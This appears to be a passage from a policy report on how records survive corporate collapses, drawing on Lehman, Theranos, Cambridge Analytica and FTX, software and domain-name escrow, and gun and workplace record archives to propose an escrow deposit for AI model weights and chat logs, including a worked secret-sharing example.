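The Lehman examiner's team used search terms to pick out the most promising documents. It also requested material from outside companies and government agencies, and collected more than five million documents, or about 40 million pages. Lawyers first sorted these by topic and passed the important ones to specialists, according to a passage from the examiner's report quoted in Memex's *Behind the Valukas report into Lehman Brothers*. The team reviewed 34 million pages, equivalent to about one in 10,000 of those Lehman held. It could easily have missed documents that used none of the search terms.

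This work took nearly 50 full-time lawyers, dozens more on particular assignments, more than 70 contract lawyers to review documents, and a large group of financial consultants. The bankruptcy estate paid tens of millions of dollars for the examination.

Valukas also interviewed more than 250 people, most of whom could still remember the events. For Lehman's auditor, he agreed to an unusual procedure in which two to five of its representatives answered each question together. Valukas and Byman praise this method for producing a clear, consistent record. It was quick, but it could hide differences in what the representatives remembered, which an investigator might want to know about.

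The examiner's report on Lehman Brothers came out in March 2010, with 2,209 pages of text and about 2,000 pages of appendices. beSpacific's *Court Appointed Examiner Issues Extensive Report on Lehman Brothers Collapse* summarizes the report's finding that the bank failed for several reasons, including bad mortgage holdings, and that it had hidden its condition with "materially misleading" accounting. Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman raised cash against some of its assets and recorded these short-term loans as sales. This temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in 2008. Staff messages showed that employees knew the technique's purpose, and in one email a senior executive called it "another drug we R on".

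Valukas found enough evidence to support possible claims against senior executives and the auditor, but prosecutors never charged any Lehman executive. The report cites more than 3,500 documents, and Stanford University hosts a copy with links to them (Valukas, in *Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. Chapter 11 Proceedings Examiner's Report*). Readers can check his conclusions against the documents he selected, but not against the millions of pages he left out.

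### Theranos: a copy that nobody could open

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. It kept patients' results and the laboratory's quality checks in a database called the Laboratory Information System, which ran on the company's own servers in Newark, California. In 2018 a federal grand jury subpoenaed a working copy of the database.

On July 25 the government also asked for any software needed to open or search the database. According to Sidley's summary of a later court ruling, the law firm WilmerHale described the necessary software in its reply but did not mention that the copy would be encrypted. Internal emails showed that opening the copy would require a password and a private key, which is a separate file. The same day, an employee preparing the copy warned one of the company's lawyers that the LIS was more like a "whole system with layers of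 applications and data" and that a bare database might not be enough.

Theranos delivered the copy on August 27. The company began taking the servers apart two days later and left the building on August 31, according to eDiscovery Today (2021). Logikcull's *Theranos Trial Kicks Off* reports that employees had warned that the key was on a set of linked disks and that dismantling the disks would destroy it. Investigators spent September and October trying to open the copy before they learned that nobody could supply the key, and by then the company was dissolving.

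In the criminal case against Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, each side blamed the other for the loss of the company's database. Prosecutors said the company had destroyed it after giving them a useless copy. They argued that the missing data would have hurt Holmes, and described one set of results as so inaccurate that it was "essentially a coin toss" whether a patient got the right one (SFist (2021)). Law & Crime reported from a hearing that Holmes's lawyers accused the government of failing to preserve what they called the most critical evidence in her favor. Holmes cited the loss in a motion to suppress evidence, which the judge denied in August 2021.

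The two sides disagreed more about blame than about events. Theranos made the copy, failed to tell investigators about the key and dismantled the original. The government had four days in which the original was intact or only partly dismantled. If it had sent a technician to open the copy in Newark before the shutdown, it would probably have found the problem in time. Checking the hash would not have revealed the problem, because a perfect copy of an encrypted file has the right hash but is still unreadable without the key.

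Without the database, prosecutors relied on patients, former laboratory staff and a federal inspection report. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Six months later another jury, also without the database, convicted the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients, so the missing database may not explain Holmes's acquittals. Nobody can now use the LIS to calculate how often the tests were wrong or to tell a particular patient whether to trust a result.

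### Cambridge Analytica: evidence seized, studied and destroyed

Cambridge Analytica used personal data to target political advertising. It was the public face of the British group SCL, which had bought information taken from Facebook by an app that the academic Aleksandr Kogan had built. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), searched the company's London offices under a warrant on March 23, 2018. Less than six weeks later, the company announced it was closing and going into administration, a UK insolvency procedure.

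The evidence was already in poor condition. The ICO (2020) told Parliament in its final letter that employees searched the servers in early 2016 for data from Kogan's company and deleted what they found. Around April 2017, when chief executive Alexander Nix certified to Facebook that all the data was gone, staff ran scripts to delete more of it from databases and backups, but were unsure how well this had worked. Data had also spread to personal Gmail accounts, file-sharing sites, another company and two universities. The ICO attributed much of this to poor habits and found no sign that staff used several email accounts to mislead it.

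The regulator reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Several devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Its investigators therefore worked backward from emails, contracts, invoices, code and surviving pieces of datasets.

The ICO learned a good deal about the company's methods. The company had matched Kogan's data on about 30 million American voters with commercial and electoral records, then used widely available software to predict people's personalities and politics. It claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on every American adult, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Some employees privately doubted that the predictions were reliable. The ICO also concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the data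 the company received was about American voters.

But the ICO could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, or which data it had used. The ICO also had no complete list of the company's datasets. With provenance records and dated logs, it might have been able to trace one person's Facebook data through the model to an advertisement.

The company's collapse also made it harder for the regulator to enforce its orders. The ICO had ordered SCL Elections, a company in the group, to give an American academic the data it held about him. When SCL Elections failed to comply, the ICO prosecuted it and obtained a fine, but the company was by then in administration (International Institute of Communications, *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data*, 2020). The academic never got his full file, and the fine could mainly hurt the company's creditors.

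After the investigation, the ICO began returning the seized material to the administrators, as the warrants required. It first made sure that "any data, models and derivatives" were destroyed where necessary. The destruction protected the people whose data was involved, but it left the ICO's letter as the main evidence of how the models worked. Nobody outside the ICO can repeat its analysis or test its view that the models were less powerful than the company claimed.

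### FTX: records that nobody made

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its new chief executive, John Ray, had also managed Enron after its collapse, and he had far fewer records to work with at FTX. Gamboa and Daniel (2022) quote him calling FTX's collapse a "paperless bankruptcy".

Deleted messages were part of the problem. In *FTX + SBF Chapter 11 (Bankruptcy) Court Filing*, Ray (2022) told the court that founder Sam Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps set to delete messages after a short time, and encouraged employees to do the same. Bankman-Fried later testified that he believed the company's retention policy allowed this, the same defense Andersen had offered 20 years earlier.

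Many other records had never been created, so no litigation hold could have saved them. *FTX execs 'joked internally' about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) describes the new management's first report, which found that 56 companies in the group had produced no financial statements. Another 35 used QuickBooks, accounting software for small businesses, along with spreadsheets, shared folders and chat messages. Staff submitted expenses in the messaging app Slack, and managers approved them with an emoji. Insiders also borrowed money from Alameda, FTX's sister trading firm, and no documents from the time explain why.

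Ray's team had to rebuild the accounts from other evidence. A month after the filing, *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022) described dozens of terabytes of documents and data, including records of billions of transactions. Specialists traced cryptocurrency transfers, many of which were also visible on public blockchains that FTX could not alter. By April 2023 the team had reviewed over a million documents, including some surviving Signal messages, and interviewed 19 employees, according to Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange’s New Management*. In its second report, that June, the team put FTX's debt to customers at about $8.7 billion (The Block).

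Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified about conversations that had left no written record. Prosecutors also had a dated log of changes to FTX's software, which showed when programmers had added a setting that let Alameda's account fall below zero, in effect letting it spend customers' money. The log was some of the best evidence in the case, although the company's executives had been careless about almost every other kind of record. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven charges after deliberating for less than five hours, as Fortune (2023) reported.

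The court-appointed examiner, Robert Cleary, added little new evidence. He began work in March 2024, 16 months after the filing and two months after the Third Circuit's ruling. The court asked him mainly to summarize and assess other people's investigations. Cleary (2024) writes in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* that he generally did not interview witnesses or re-examine original documents that others had reviewed.

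Cleary concluded that these investigations had established the facts about fraud by former employees, though he recommended further work on a few questions, including possible misconduct at FTX's American exchange. But much of his material came from Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that was leading the company's investigation and had advised FTX before it collapsed. His report is a useful guide to what others found, but a much weaker check than Valukas's examination of Lehman, where the examiner's own staff read the documents and questioned the witnesses.

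### Losses and rescuers

| Case | Main type of loss | What was lost | Who rescued records | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron and Andersen | Destroyed | Auditor's papers, probably including drafts and notes | FERC, then researchers who copied the emails | Emails; an uncertain part of the trading data |
| Lehman Brothers | No major loss, but too much to read | Nothing central that the examiner reported | Court-appointed examiner | His report and the documents it cites |
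| Theranos | Unreadable | Patients' test results and quality checks | Nobody | Witnesses' accounts and inspection findings |
| Cambridge Analytica | Scattered, and partly destroyed | The link between the Facebook data and particular campaigns | ICO | The ICO's account, without the models it destroyed |
| FTX | Never made, or automatically deleted | Reliable accounts and records of decisions | New management and prosecutors | Rebuilt accounts, software history and testimony |

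Whoever rescued the records had legal powers, money and a reason to start quickly. The ICO searched Cambridge Analytica before it failed, Ray took over FTX on the day it filed for bankruptcy, and FERC began investigating within about two months of Enron's bankruptcy. Theranos is the exception, because the company made the copy itself and dismantled the original before any outsider had checked the copy. In the Character.AI case, the states will not depend on the buyer for anything they obtain before the sale closes.

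The rescuers collected records for their own purposes, not to build an archive. FERC was looking for price manipulation, Valukas for legal claims and Ray for money to repay customers. Once they had what they needed, they had little reason to look after the rest, which may be why parts of the Enron trading data went missing. The ICO had a legal reason to destroy material it had worked hard to collect. An AI company's records could likewise survive its bankruptcy but disappear from a regulator's storage ten years later.

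Five cases can't show how often records survive a collapse, and records probably survived better in these five than in most. All five were famous, involved a great deal of money or political interest, and left enough evidence for somebody to write a long report. When a small company's records vanish, there is usually no report to study. A small chatbot start-up that can't pay its cloud bill is much more likely to lose its records this way than to be investigated by an examiner with a large legal team.

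### Where AI records differ

The volume of AI records is less of an obstacle than it might seem. At the length assumed earlier, Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would take up about 96 terabytes, roughly a thirtieth of the size of Lehman's documents. A year of traffic at the hypothetical very large provider would take up 48 petabytes, 16 times what Lehman held. An examiner today could also have a model read the records first, as Anthropic did, but the model would miss things too, and someone would have to measure how many it missed.

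Privacy is a greater difficulty. Enron's emails survived because FERC published them and people made copies, but even those office emails contained so much private information that FERC had to withdraw data. Nobody could responsibly publish the conversations of Character.AI's users. Chats therefore can't be protected by public copying, as Enron's emails were, and will depend on a few custodians who keep them secret. System prompts, test results and descriptions of training data contain much less about individual users, so wide copying could protect them if the buyer of the company's technology didn't object to losing its trade secrets.

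AI records also depend more on running software. Anyone can read an old email, but a chatbot resembles the system the Theranos employee described, with its layers of applications. Lehman had more than 2,600 software systems, many of them outdated, and the examiner's advisers had to learn how to use the relevant ones, but they could then export a table of figures and read it. Nobody can read model weights that way, so a custodian that has never run its copy of a model takes the same risk as the Theranos prosecutors. The custodian would need to start the model independently and check its replies against some logged conversations before the company shuts its servers down.

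Witnesses can also replace less of the missing evidence at an AI company. FTX's executives could explain what they had agreed in deleted messages, and the other party to a transfer often had its own record of it. An AI company's staff can testify that they ignored a warning about medical advice, but they can't describe a conversation they never saw, and the model has no reliable memory of it. If the heart patient has died and the log is gone, the only remaining record of what the chatbot said may be on the patient's phone.

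## Escrow: depositing records and weights with a third party

In escrow, a company deposits material with a third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions. This puts a copy outside the company before trouble starts, whereas the investigators who rescued records from Enron, Cambridge Analytica and FTX arrived afterwards. Software customers use escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's collapse, and it is compulsory in the internet's domain name system. Both arrangements exist to keep a service running, so they would need changes to preserve evidence of what an AI system did.

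### How software escrow works

A company that licenses payroll software usually receives a program it can run, but not the source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to repair it. If the developer closes, nobody can maintain the program. The escrow agent Escode describes the usual remedy in Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026):

1. The developer, the customer and the agent sign a contract that lists what the developer will deposit and what will trigger a release.
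2. The developer deposits the source code, with instructions for turning it into a working program. The standard contract that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes allows 30 days for this.
3. The developer updates the deposit with each release, or lets the agent's software copy changes every day.
4. The agent verifies the deposit.
5. If the developer becomes insolvent, stops supporting the product or commits a serious breach, the agent gives the material to the customer, who may use it only to keep its own system going.

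The simplest verification confirms that the files open and contain no viruses. In a full build, an independent engineer tries to produce a working program from the deposit alone. For cloud software, the agent can also simulate the developer's disappearance and try to restore the service. Escode charges from £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification.

Unverified deposits are often useless. Iron Mountain, a records company that used to run a large escrow business, reported in 2009 in *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed further input from programmers. Its undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* says that over 76% of the deposits sent to it for analysis were incomplete. Iron Mountain sold verification, so it had an interest in high figures, but its explanation is believable. Developers often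 forget to include build instructions and tools made by other companies because they use them every day and no longer notice them.

Developers can also dispute a release. According to Iron Mountain's *The case for technology escrow*, the company then generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge. A long wait could be disastrous for a customer that has to pay its staff within days, but it would matter less to an investigator, as long as the agent kept the deposit in the meantime.

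### When the developer goes bankrupt

Escrow contracts usually list bankruptcy as a reason for release, but US law makes it a risky one to rely on. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company keep or reject contracts that both sides still have to perform, which include many software licenses. Under section 365(e), the other side generally can't end or change such a contract solely because the company became insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. A clause that releases source code on the day of the filing arguably does that, so a court might refuse to enforce it.

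In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology license, and the licensee lost the right to use the technology. Congress responded in 1988 with Section 365(n), which gives licensees some protection. A licensee whose license is rejected can treat the contract as terminated or keep its rights to the intellectual property, according to the statutory text in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008).

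A licensee that keeps its rights when the licensor goes bankrupt must keep paying royalties. According to Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009), the licensee also keeps its rights under supplementary agreements, which should include escrow contracts. Westermeier and Warden (2010) add that collecting escrowed source code may be an exception to the rule against taking a bankrupt company's property.

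This protection has limits. The law firm Finnegan warns that licensees keep only the rights they had when the bankruptcy began, so the license has to mention the source code in advance. The bankrupt company also no longer has to maintain the software. Skadden (2010) found surprisingly few published decisions in the section's first 20 years, so courts had little occasion to settle the details.

Model weights probably qualify as intellectual property under section 365(n), because the Bankruptcy Code's definition includes trade secrets. It is less clear whether chat logs qualify. More importantly, the section protects only licensees. A hospital whose license for a chatbot model included an escrow clause might obtain the weights and test them, but the heart patient's family could not, because using a chatbot doesn't make someone a licensee of its weights.

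An evidence deposit should therefore not depend on section 365(n). The custodian could own its copy from the day of the deposit and release it for reasons unrelated to the company's finances. If the company later went bankrupt, it could stop making deposits, but the earlier ones would not belong to the estate. A trustee might challenge a transfer made shortly before the filing, but the creditors would have lost little because the company still had the original.

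### RegisterFly and the domain name system

A registrar sells domain names to the public, and a registry runs the master database for an ending such as .com. If a registrar loses its customer records, people may be unable to show that they own their names. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, requires both kinds of company to deposit records with a third party, but it took the registrars' deposits seriously only after a registrar failed.

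That registrar was RegisterFly, which had about 100,000 customers and a million domain names. ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007) describes how an ownership dispute disrupted the company and customers lost names that RegisterFly had failed to renew. ICANN sent two employees to copy the registration data, but RegisterFly refused to let them in. On March 5, 2007, it handed over only part of what ICANN had demanded (ICANN, 2007). On May 9, a federal court held RegisterFly in contempt, partly for not providing complete data. On May 29, a larger registrar, GoDaddy, agreed to take over the names, according to GNSO, ICANN's policy body for such domains.

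In *Registerfly Victims Are Really Stuck Now*, Levine complained that ICANN had never set up the escrow system that was supposed to hold registrars' customer data. He dated the escrow requirement to 2000 in a later message, quoted in *Re* (Fergie, 2007).

Registries were already making deposits, and their contracts mentioned a program that ICANN would supply to verify each one. ICANN (2007) reported in March of that year that nobody had developed the program and that no ICANN document defined the purpose of the deposits. Registries and their escrow agents had written their own verification programs.

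ICANN hired Iron Mountain that November and planned to enroll every registrar within six months, as internetnews.me (2007) reported. The current procedure, in ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024), leaves little to judgment:

1. Every registrar deposits its complete data once a week in a fixed format. The busiest also deposit changes on the other days.
2. The registrar computes a hash of each file, then compresses, encrypts and signs the files.
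3. The agent checks the hashes, the signature and every record. One faulty record makes the whole deposit fail.
4. Within 24 hours, the agent tells ICANN whether the deposit was valid, faulty or missing.
5. If ICANN sends a signed request, the agent releases the data within 24 hours, unless the law requires additional notice.

Registrars can use ICANN's designated escrow agent for free or pay another approved agent with which they have no ties. ICANN pays the designated agent, and the German registry DENIC took over that role from Iron Mountain's successor, according to Domain Incite's *DENIC kicks out NCC as ICANN’s sole escrow agent*. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026) requires registries to start making deposits within 14 days after their domain ending goes live.

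### How often anyone has needed the deposits

ICANN's *Group 2 Topic* (2023) counts 141 approved transfers between 2018 and 2022 that followed the end of a registrar's contract or a voluntary handover. That figure does not show how often ICANN opened a deposit, because a cooperative registrar can supply the data itself. Nine approved transfers, which may or may not be among the 141, involved at least 50,000 domain names, and two of those nine were involuntary. ICANN also says that outdated or incomplete escrow data sometimes made it harder to find a registrar willing to take over.

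If a registry fails, data alone isn't enough, because someone has to keep its domain names working. ICANN has contracts with three emergency operators, in Canada, China and the UK. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* lists five functions they can take over, including directing internet traffic to the right servers and continuing the escrow deposits. According to Nominet's *Emergency Backend Registry Operator*, existing names keep working in emergency mode, but nobody can register, renew or transfer one.

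According to Nominet, the British operator, seven domain endings had entered ICANN's Emergency Back-End Registry Operator program by July 2024. Four had no customers, and the other three had fewer than 2,000 names between them. Nearly all of those names were under .desi, whose placement in the program ICANN announced in *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program* (2023). These cases show that the handover works for very small registries, but no large registry has gone through it yet.

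The first case, .wed, also shows that an emergency can last for years. It entered the program in December 2017. ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) set a goal of finding a new operator by the end of 2021, but by July 2024 the plan had not produced one, according to Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*. *Six more gTLDs shown the door, five may be auctioned* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ICANN ended the operator's contracts for .nowruz and the four endings without customers.

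The domain system's format checks and 24-hour reports would suit AI records well, and a missed deposit would be an early sign that a company was in trouble. The system's retention rule would not suit AI records, because approved agents must normally destroy deposits after a year. Last year's list of owners is of little use for running a domain, but someone investigating an AI incident usually needs the old version of the records.

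ICANN also has unusual leverage because a company needs its accreditation to be a registrar, even though ICANN isn't a government agency. AI developers don't need a contract with any comparable body, so the pressure to deposit records and weights would have to come from a law, a government purchasing rule or an insurer.

### Services and proposals for AI

Companies already sell escrow for AI systems. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* describes a service that copies models, prompts, agents and workflows into a vault every day and checks monthly for missing files. The service starts at $599 a month, or $1,019 with up to four test rebuilds a year. Escode's list of AI material includes weights, training settings, hardware requirements and descriptions of how the training data was structured.

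These escrow services are meant to keep a customer's business going. Escode wants the deposit to match the version in current use, but an investigator needs the version that was in use on the day of the incident. Neither company lists inference logs among the AI material to be deposited, although the database backups on Escode's general list might contain some.

As in a sale, a start-up can hand over only what it has. Codekeeper won't accept the weights of a model that a customer accesses through another company, so the model's developer would have to deposit them itself.

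A 2026 US Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain frontier models at least 21 days in advance, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This access would help the agency test a model, but the agency would not necessarily keep a copy. The EU requires a foreign developer's representative to hold the technical documentation, which is closer to a deposit but doesn't include weights.

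Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, propose something closer to an evidence deposit. Their optional "preservation package" would hold records for automated decisions that someone may need to check after the model is no longer available. They cite a count of 22 models retired by three providers, a median of 16.4 months after release. The EU's ten-year retention rule for high-risk systems covers documents but not a working model.

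A law requiring deposits may be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state AI bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. If that pattern holds, legislatures may not require deposits until a few large developers already make them voluntarily.

### A deposit designed for evidence

An AI evidence deposit could combine the domain system's routine with the contents that an investigator needs:

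| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Contents | Weights, the software that runs them, dated system prompts and filters, test results, provenance records, incident reports, flagged chats and a random sample of other chats |
| Frequency | Each model version before release or wide internal use; prompts and filters whenever they change; chats weekly |
| Verification | A hash check on every deposit, and a test run of every model version |
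| Retention | At least ten years, with old versions kept alongside new ones |
| Release | A court order, a regulator's lawful demand or an approved research request |
| Funding | The developer pays while it operates, and a fund or bond pays afterwards |

Companies should make a new deposit whenever the system changes, because a model's name is a poor guide to its behavior. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how much models favor start-up founders with elite educations, and found that one model's pattern of bias changed within a year although its name stayed the same. None of the providers' contracts guaranteed a stable model or a notice period.

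A successor model is no substitute for the original either. Ku and Siddiqui reanalyzed 50 approve-or-decline cases that several models had decided. Switching from one model to its host's recommended replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, though the two models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the difference.

Verification has to include running the model, or the custodian could end up with an unusable copy, as the Theranos prosecutors did. A few hundred logged prompts should be enough for the test, as long as the custodian uses only the deposited files.

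The custodian's test should compare decisions, or how often a kind of reply appears, rather than exact text, because a model's wording can vary even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. In the experiment that Ku and Siddiqui reprocessed, each model answered every case three times at that setting. The decision varied in only 2% of the model-case pairs, but the wording of the reasons varied in 40% for one family of models and 24% for the other.

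Release should depend on who is asking and why, not on whether the company has failed. A judge could then open the deposit of a solvent company that refused to cooperate, and the rule would not conflict with section 365(e). An injured person would apply through a court. Researchers could send their tests to the custodian and receive only the results, so the weights and chats would stay under the custodian's control.

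In the heart patient's case, the custodian could run the right model with that day's system prompt a thousand times, even three years later. A 1% sample of chats would probably miss the patient's conversation, but if the chatbot had given the same dangerous advice in 1,000 chats, the sample should include about ten of them. The list leaves out staff messages because a company would be very unlikely to agree to deposit them every week, so the family would still need a litigation hold to find out who at the company knew.

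Paying for the deposit is harder after a failure than before one. New registries in the domain name system must arrange a financial bond that pays the emergency operator if the registry collapses. Domain Incite reported that in 2023 ICANN's board refused to exempt registries that serve only one brand, because there would then be no fund to draw on.

An AI bond would mostly pay for staff. Suppose a custodian needed two people at $150,000 a year each to look after one failed company's deposit. Ten years of their salaries would cost $3 million, while storing 20 large models would cost less than $10,000 at the prices given earlier. Few start-ups could put up $3 million. If a levy on many developers funded a shared custodian, the same two people could look after dozens of deposits.

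### The danger of another copy

The main objection to depositing weights is that every copy is another target for thieves. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. An escrow agent that charges a few thousand pounds a year to store payroll software is not equipped to resist a foreign intelligence service. A custodian with deposits from five leading developers would be a more attractive target than any one of them.

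This objection is strong enough to rule out ordinary commercial escrow for the most capable models, but it is weaker against an encrypted deposit. The developer must keep its working copy on computers that serve users around the clock, while the custodian can keep its copy offline. The developer can also encrypt the weights before handing them over. Custodian staff would watch the test run on the developer's own machines, record the hashes and take away only the encrypted file, which a thief could not read without the key.

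The encryption key then becomes the weak point. If one person holds it, that person can lose it, sell it or die. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among several holders so that any group of an agreed size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 5. Someone picks a random multiplier, here 3, and computes f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The three custodians receive:

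- f(1) = 8
- f(2) = 11
- f(3) = 14

Any two holders can recover the key, which is the value at x = 0. The first and second see that the value rises by 3 in one step, so the key is 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step and gives the same key.

One custodian alone learns nothing about the key. The share 8 would also fit a key of 10 with a multiplier of 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible keys has exactly one multiplier that fits, so all remain equally likely. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess. Requiring three custodians instead of two means adding an x² term to the formula, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

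With five custodians and a threshold of three, the key is lost if three or more fail. If each fails independently with probability 0.2 over the life of the archive, the chance of that is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A single custodian would lose it with probability 0.2. The next table shows how the choice of threshold trades the risk of loss against the risk of theft, assuming that thieves or insiders independently obtain each custodian's share with probability 0.05.

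| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of losing the key | Chance of someone stealing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.0000003 |

A 6% chance of losing the only evidence is still high. The custodians can reduce it by replacing a failed member promptly, since any three remaining members can issue a new set of shares. They should also keep the encrypted file in more than one place, because the key is useless without the file.

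The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. Five custodians that rely on the same cloud company or the same grant could all fail in the same year. Three could also collude, or one government could order three of them to hand over their shares. Using custodians in different countries with different funding would make both problems less likely, but would also slow decisions about legitimate requests.

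Splitting the key can't determine who should have access. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of holding the hidden identities of people behind AI agents, and warns that escrow concentrates power in whoever controls it. It advises against using escrow where courts can't restrain whoever has that control. The same concern applies to an archive of weights and private chats, particularly if the state is the party most likely to misuse it.

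Opening the archive creates a risk, because the computer that runs the model has to hold the complete key for a while. The developer should encrypt each model version and each batch of chats with a different key, so that an attacker who compromised that computer during the heart patient's case would get only one old model.

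## Institutions that take over records when an organization closes

If a company closes without having made an escrow deposit, its records survive only if an institution takes them in. In a few industries, a law names that institution. Elsewhere, archives have obtained the papers of failed or disgraced companies through lawsuits or by asking a liquidator for them.

### Closed gun dealers

When an American gun dealer closes and nobody takes over the business, the Gun Control Act of 1968 requires it to send its sales records to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) within 30 days. The bureau scans the records and uses them to trace guns found at crime scenes. Staff at its National Tracing Center start from the markings on the gun, contact the manufacturer or importer, and follow the chain of sales to the first retail buyer. The dealer looks up the retail sale itself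 if it is still open, and otherwise the staff search the scanned records.

The center's archive held about 1.3 billion images in June 2025 and was receiving about 6.8 million records a month, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). The center ran 614,995 traces in fiscal year 2024. Roughly 75% of requests produce a usable lead, according to an ATF fact sheet (2026). Its examples include the rifle from the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Press reports at the time said the shop that sold the rifle had since closed, so the sale record came from this archive.

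Congress banned any federal registry of guns or gun owners in 1986, which limits how ATF can search the images. Staff can look them up by a dealer's license number or a gun's serial number, but not by a person's name. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* notes that government auditors found in 2016 that the system complied with the ban. Under ATF's *Records Search Requests Program*, only ATF and accredited police agencies can request a search, as part of a criminal investigation.

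A gun sold in 1995 may be easier to trace if the dealer has since closed. ATF counted 49,920 successful traces in fiscal 2024 that needed records more than 20 years old, and 48,319 traces that used closed dealers' records of that age. If the two counts are comparable, nearly all the traces that needed old records depended on ATF's archive. This is probably because between 1985 and 2022 dealers who stayed in business could discard sales records after 20 years, while ATF kept everything it received.

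That advantage may not last, because in May 2026 ATF proposed to keep closed dealers' records for only 20 or 30 years after receiving them. ATF argues that old guns have often changed hands since the first sale, that storage is a burden, and that a smaller archive would ease fears of a registry. Everytown, a gun-control group, points out in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) that the rule would allow dealers to destroy old records but require ATF to do so. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons 2026) estimates that the rule could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. This is probably too high, because it is roughly the number of traces that now use records over 20 years old, and ATF would count the 20 or 30 years from when it received a record, not from when the gun was sold.

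Representative Michael Cloud, who opposes ATF's archive of firearm records, asked the president in September to destroy the records, which by then numbered 1,414,088,513 (Edwards, 2026, *ATF Contends 1.4 Billion Firearm Records Do Not Constitute a Gun Registry*). The lobby group Gun Owners of America argues that ATF has only turned off searches by name and could turn them back on. Hackers broke into ATF in 2026, but the bureau says they did not reach these records. In November a House subcommittee held a hearing on the bureau, and the committee chairman warned in a news release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the bureau's retention policies must not violate gun owners' constitutional rights.

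An archive of chatbot conversations would face the same suspicion with better reason, since a chat reveals much more than a gun purchase. Few people would trust a promise not to search by name if the custodian could change its mind. Splitting the decryption key among several custodians would be more convincing. The serial number is still worth copying, because if the app displayed a number for each conversation, the heart patient's family could find it on the phone and ask for that one chat without anyone needing a searchable list of users.

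### Workplace and laboratory records

Some workplace harm appears decades later, so the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for 30 years, and medical records for the length of employment plus 30 years (*Revision to the Access to Employee Exposure and Medical Records Standard*, 2011). An employer that closes must transfer these records to its successor, which must "receive and maintain" them, as quoted in a letter from OSHA (2023). The buyer in the Character.AI sale has no reported duty of this kind.

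Until 2011 the rule also required employers with no successor to send or offer the records to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute. NIOSH wanted this requirement removed, which is a reason to be cautious about using it as a model for AI records. The institute testified in 2009 that 30 years of experience had shown a "complete lack of scientific utility of the records", which could not justify the cost. OSHA dropped the requirement in its *Standards Improvement Project Phase III* (2011), and nobody objected.

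If there is no successor, the employer now only has to tell current employees about their right of access three months before it closes (summarized in the Teamsters' *Access to Employee Exposure and Medical Records*). That notice does not reach former employees, who are more likely to have fallen ill by then, and it does not identify anyone to hold the records after the employer closes.

ATF's archive became indispensable and NIOSH's became useless, probably because ATF has a steady stream of users who all ask the same question, and every gun carries the serial number needed to answer it. NIOSH received files from many unrelated employers and had no comparable stream of requests. A custodian for AI records could easily end up like NIOSH if it accepted whatever a liquidator sent, in any format, and waited for researchers to turn up.

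Other parts of the OSHA rule would transfer well:

- If a worker's own exposure records are missing, the worker can see those of colleagues who did similar jobs. The heart patient's family could likewise ask for de-identified chats in which other users asked about the same drug.
- Employers may discard laboratory worksheets after a year if they keep the results, the sampling method and a summary for 30. AI companies could treat the bulkiest test logs the same way, though the discarded part is where Anthropic found its fourth incident.
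- An employer can remove trade secrets from a record. If this makes it hard to tell where and when an exposure happened, the employer has to supply other information that shows it.

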